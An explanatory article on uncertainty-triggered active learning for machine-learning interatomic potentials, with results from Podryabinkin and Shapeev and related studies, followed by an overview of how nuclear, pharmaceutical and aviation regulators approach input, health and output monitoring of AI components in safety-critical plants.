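*Long-range machine-learning potentials with environment-dependent charges enable predicting LO-TO splitting* (2026) still uses this loop, for sodium chloride. Thresholds vary between studies. *Microstructural Insights into Fast Ion Transport in Solid Electrolytes via Multiscale Modeling* (2025) records at a grade of 1.4 and stops at 5, grading each atom's surroundings separately. According to *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025), grading each atom separately makes the check more sensitive. A single grade for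 thousands of atoms can hide one atom in an unusual position.

The system has to compute the grade throughout the run. In the liquid magnesium simulations in *Systematic Atomic Structure Datasets for Machine Learning Potentials* (2022), potentials trained on too little data started with low grades but later passed the recording threshold, and one also passed the stopping threshold.

### What retraining on demand saves

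Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated 128 lithium atoms at 300 K to measure how the threshold affected their original method's accuracy and the amount of computation it needed. The table gives force errors in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å).

| Threshold | DFT calculations | Typical force error | Largest force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
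| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 cut the number of DFT calculations by 89% and barely changed the typical error, but the largest error more than doubled. The grade also roughly predicted the force error, which for 95% of arrangements was between 0.04 and 0.22 eV/Å times the grade.

The next test measured how long a simulation at lithium's melting temperature could run before atoms came impossibly close together. With a fixed potential, half the runs failed within about 15 picoseconds. Adding a DFT calculation every 100 steps extended this to 150 picoseconds but required 1,500 calculations. With the extrapolation grade, the simulation ran for the equivalent of 500,000 picoseconds without failing and needed only about 50 additional calculations. If anything, the comparison favored the fixed schedule, because Podryabinkin and Shapeev left out its runs that failed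 in the first five picoseconds. More frequent DFT calculations would probably have made that schedule more reliable, but would also have taken more computing time.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev also raised the temperature of a simulated crystal from 450 K to 900 K, which melted it. Potentials trained only on crystals had force errors of about 12 eV/Å on the liquid, and training on liquid arrangements reduced them to 0.06 eV/Å. The method received no information about the temperature change, but it triggered most of its DFT calculations in the first tenth of a picosecond after the crystal melted.

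*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than 70 studies of this and related methods. It reports that choosing the training data this way often cuts the number of DFT calculations by a factor of ten for potentials built for one material. Shapeev helped develop the extrapolation grade, so the review is not fully independent, but it also discusses the method's failures.

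Hodapp and Shapeev succeeded with a defect in tungsten that was too large to simulate with DFT. They cut out the neighbourhoods of about 100 atoms with high grades, turned each into a small crystal, and ran DFT on those. With only 20 to 40 training arrangements, they estimated that moving the defect takes a stress of 2.29 gigapascals, which is within the range of earlier DFT estimates (1.71 to 2.8 gigapascals).

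Many researchers now start with a large potential trained on many materials and fine-tune it for one task using flagged arrangements. Fine-tuning can make the potential less accurate on its original training data, so some teams keep a sample of that data in the training set.

Chepkasov and colleagues also warn that flagged arrangements are unusual by design, so they do not represent the conditions in which the potential will be used. In at least one study, randomly chosen training data gave a better potential than flagged data did. A potential with low average errors can still fail. Kang and colleagues tested one on 112 materials and found very small errors, but for about 9% of them it was qualitatively wrong about rare events, such as the spontaneous formation of a defect. About 300 further DFT calculations, chosen partly by uncertainty, corrected the two cases the team examined.

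A plant could not safely copy the loop unchanged, because retraining can change outputs that were previously correct. After Podryabinkin and Shapeev retrained their potential on liquid lithium, its error on crystals at 300 K nearly doubled, from 0.016 to 0.030 eV/Å. Adelard warns that new training data can introduce errors that seem unrelated to the change, so engineers need to test each new version extensively. The cooling plant's engineers could still record flagged inputs and measure the true temperatures, then retrain a copy of the model offline, test it and freeze it before putting it into use.

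### Nuclear plants

Nuclear operators must show that they adequately control the risks of their activities, whether or not they use AI. The nuclear texts on AI discussed here are not binding. Adelard wrote its March 2026 report as a consultant to the UK regulator, so its recommendations are not regulatory requirements. The three regulators state in their joint paper that it is neither a set of requirements nor guidance.

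Adelard describes three kinds of monitor for an AI component:

| Monitor | What it checks | Example in the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs and operating conditions are within the range known to be safe | Flow is between 40 and 60 |
| Health | Whether the model's internal state suggests uncertainty | The members of an ensemble agree |
| Behaviour | Whether the outputs stay within safe limits | The estimated temperature changes by no more than 0.5 °C a minute |

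Adelard also separates the region in which the system is safe from the region in which tests have shown the model to be effective. Normal operation should stay inside both. The difference helps engineers choose a response. If the plant can safely run at flows from 20 to 80 but the model is effective only from 40 to 60, a flow of 65 is a reason to stop using the model but not to shut down the plant. A flow of 85 is outside the safe range, so the plant needs protection.

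Adelard does not think operators should rely heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution inputs. It recommends making models more robust and studying in advance what would happen if such an input went unnoticed. It also warns against treating a model's confidence value as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. Restricting a model to inputs that engineers have tested would be safer, but would remove much of the benefit of using AI.

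Whether a monitor can detect a failure affects how Adelard rates the risk of an AI system. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) gives these ratings:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A wrong but plausible output, such as 69.5 °C when the water is at 60 °C, may count as undetectable. Adelard thinks the UK nuclear industry is still early in the first phase of its plan for regulating and deploying AI.

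CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC put more emphasis on the system around the model. They know of no method for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail, so they suggest limiting its inputs and outputs with conventional equipment. In the plant, a mechanical stop could prevent the model from closing a cooling valve more than halfway. If the plant is safe at every valve position the stop allows, a bad output can waste energy but not overheat the water. If one regulator accepts a particular use of AI, the others may still want to assess it themselves.

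### Medicines

In the European Union, draft Annex 22 would add a chapter on AI to the guide to good manufacturing practice for medicines. Under the draft, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, manufacturers should not use dynamic, adaptive or probabilistic models in critical applications, which leaves static, deterministic ones. This would exclude a model that retrains itself whenever it receives an unfamiliar input, but a frozen model retrained offline could still qualify. Dropout sampling might also be a problem, because its outputs normally vary from run to run.

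Even for a deterministic model, the draft also expects manufacturers to check that inputs remain within the range for which they tested it. This is a form of environment monitoring.

The public consultation on the draft ran from July to October 2025. The European Medicines Agency then began reassessing the exclusion of generative and other probabilistic models, and scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026. Scilife, a software company, reports that the agency aimed to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. In November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still described the annex as a draft.

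Even a final version would be guidance. Manufacturers' binding obligations come from EU legislation, which the guide helps them interpret (IntuitionLabs, 2026). For veterinary medicines, however, requirements that used to be guidance, including an annex on computerised systems, became directly applicable law on 16 July 2026 (Mondaq, *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*).

### Aviation

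The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation in November 2025 on its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. These do not bind manufacturers or airlines while they are in draft. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks developers to monitor whether the range and distribution of inputs stay within the intended operating conditions.
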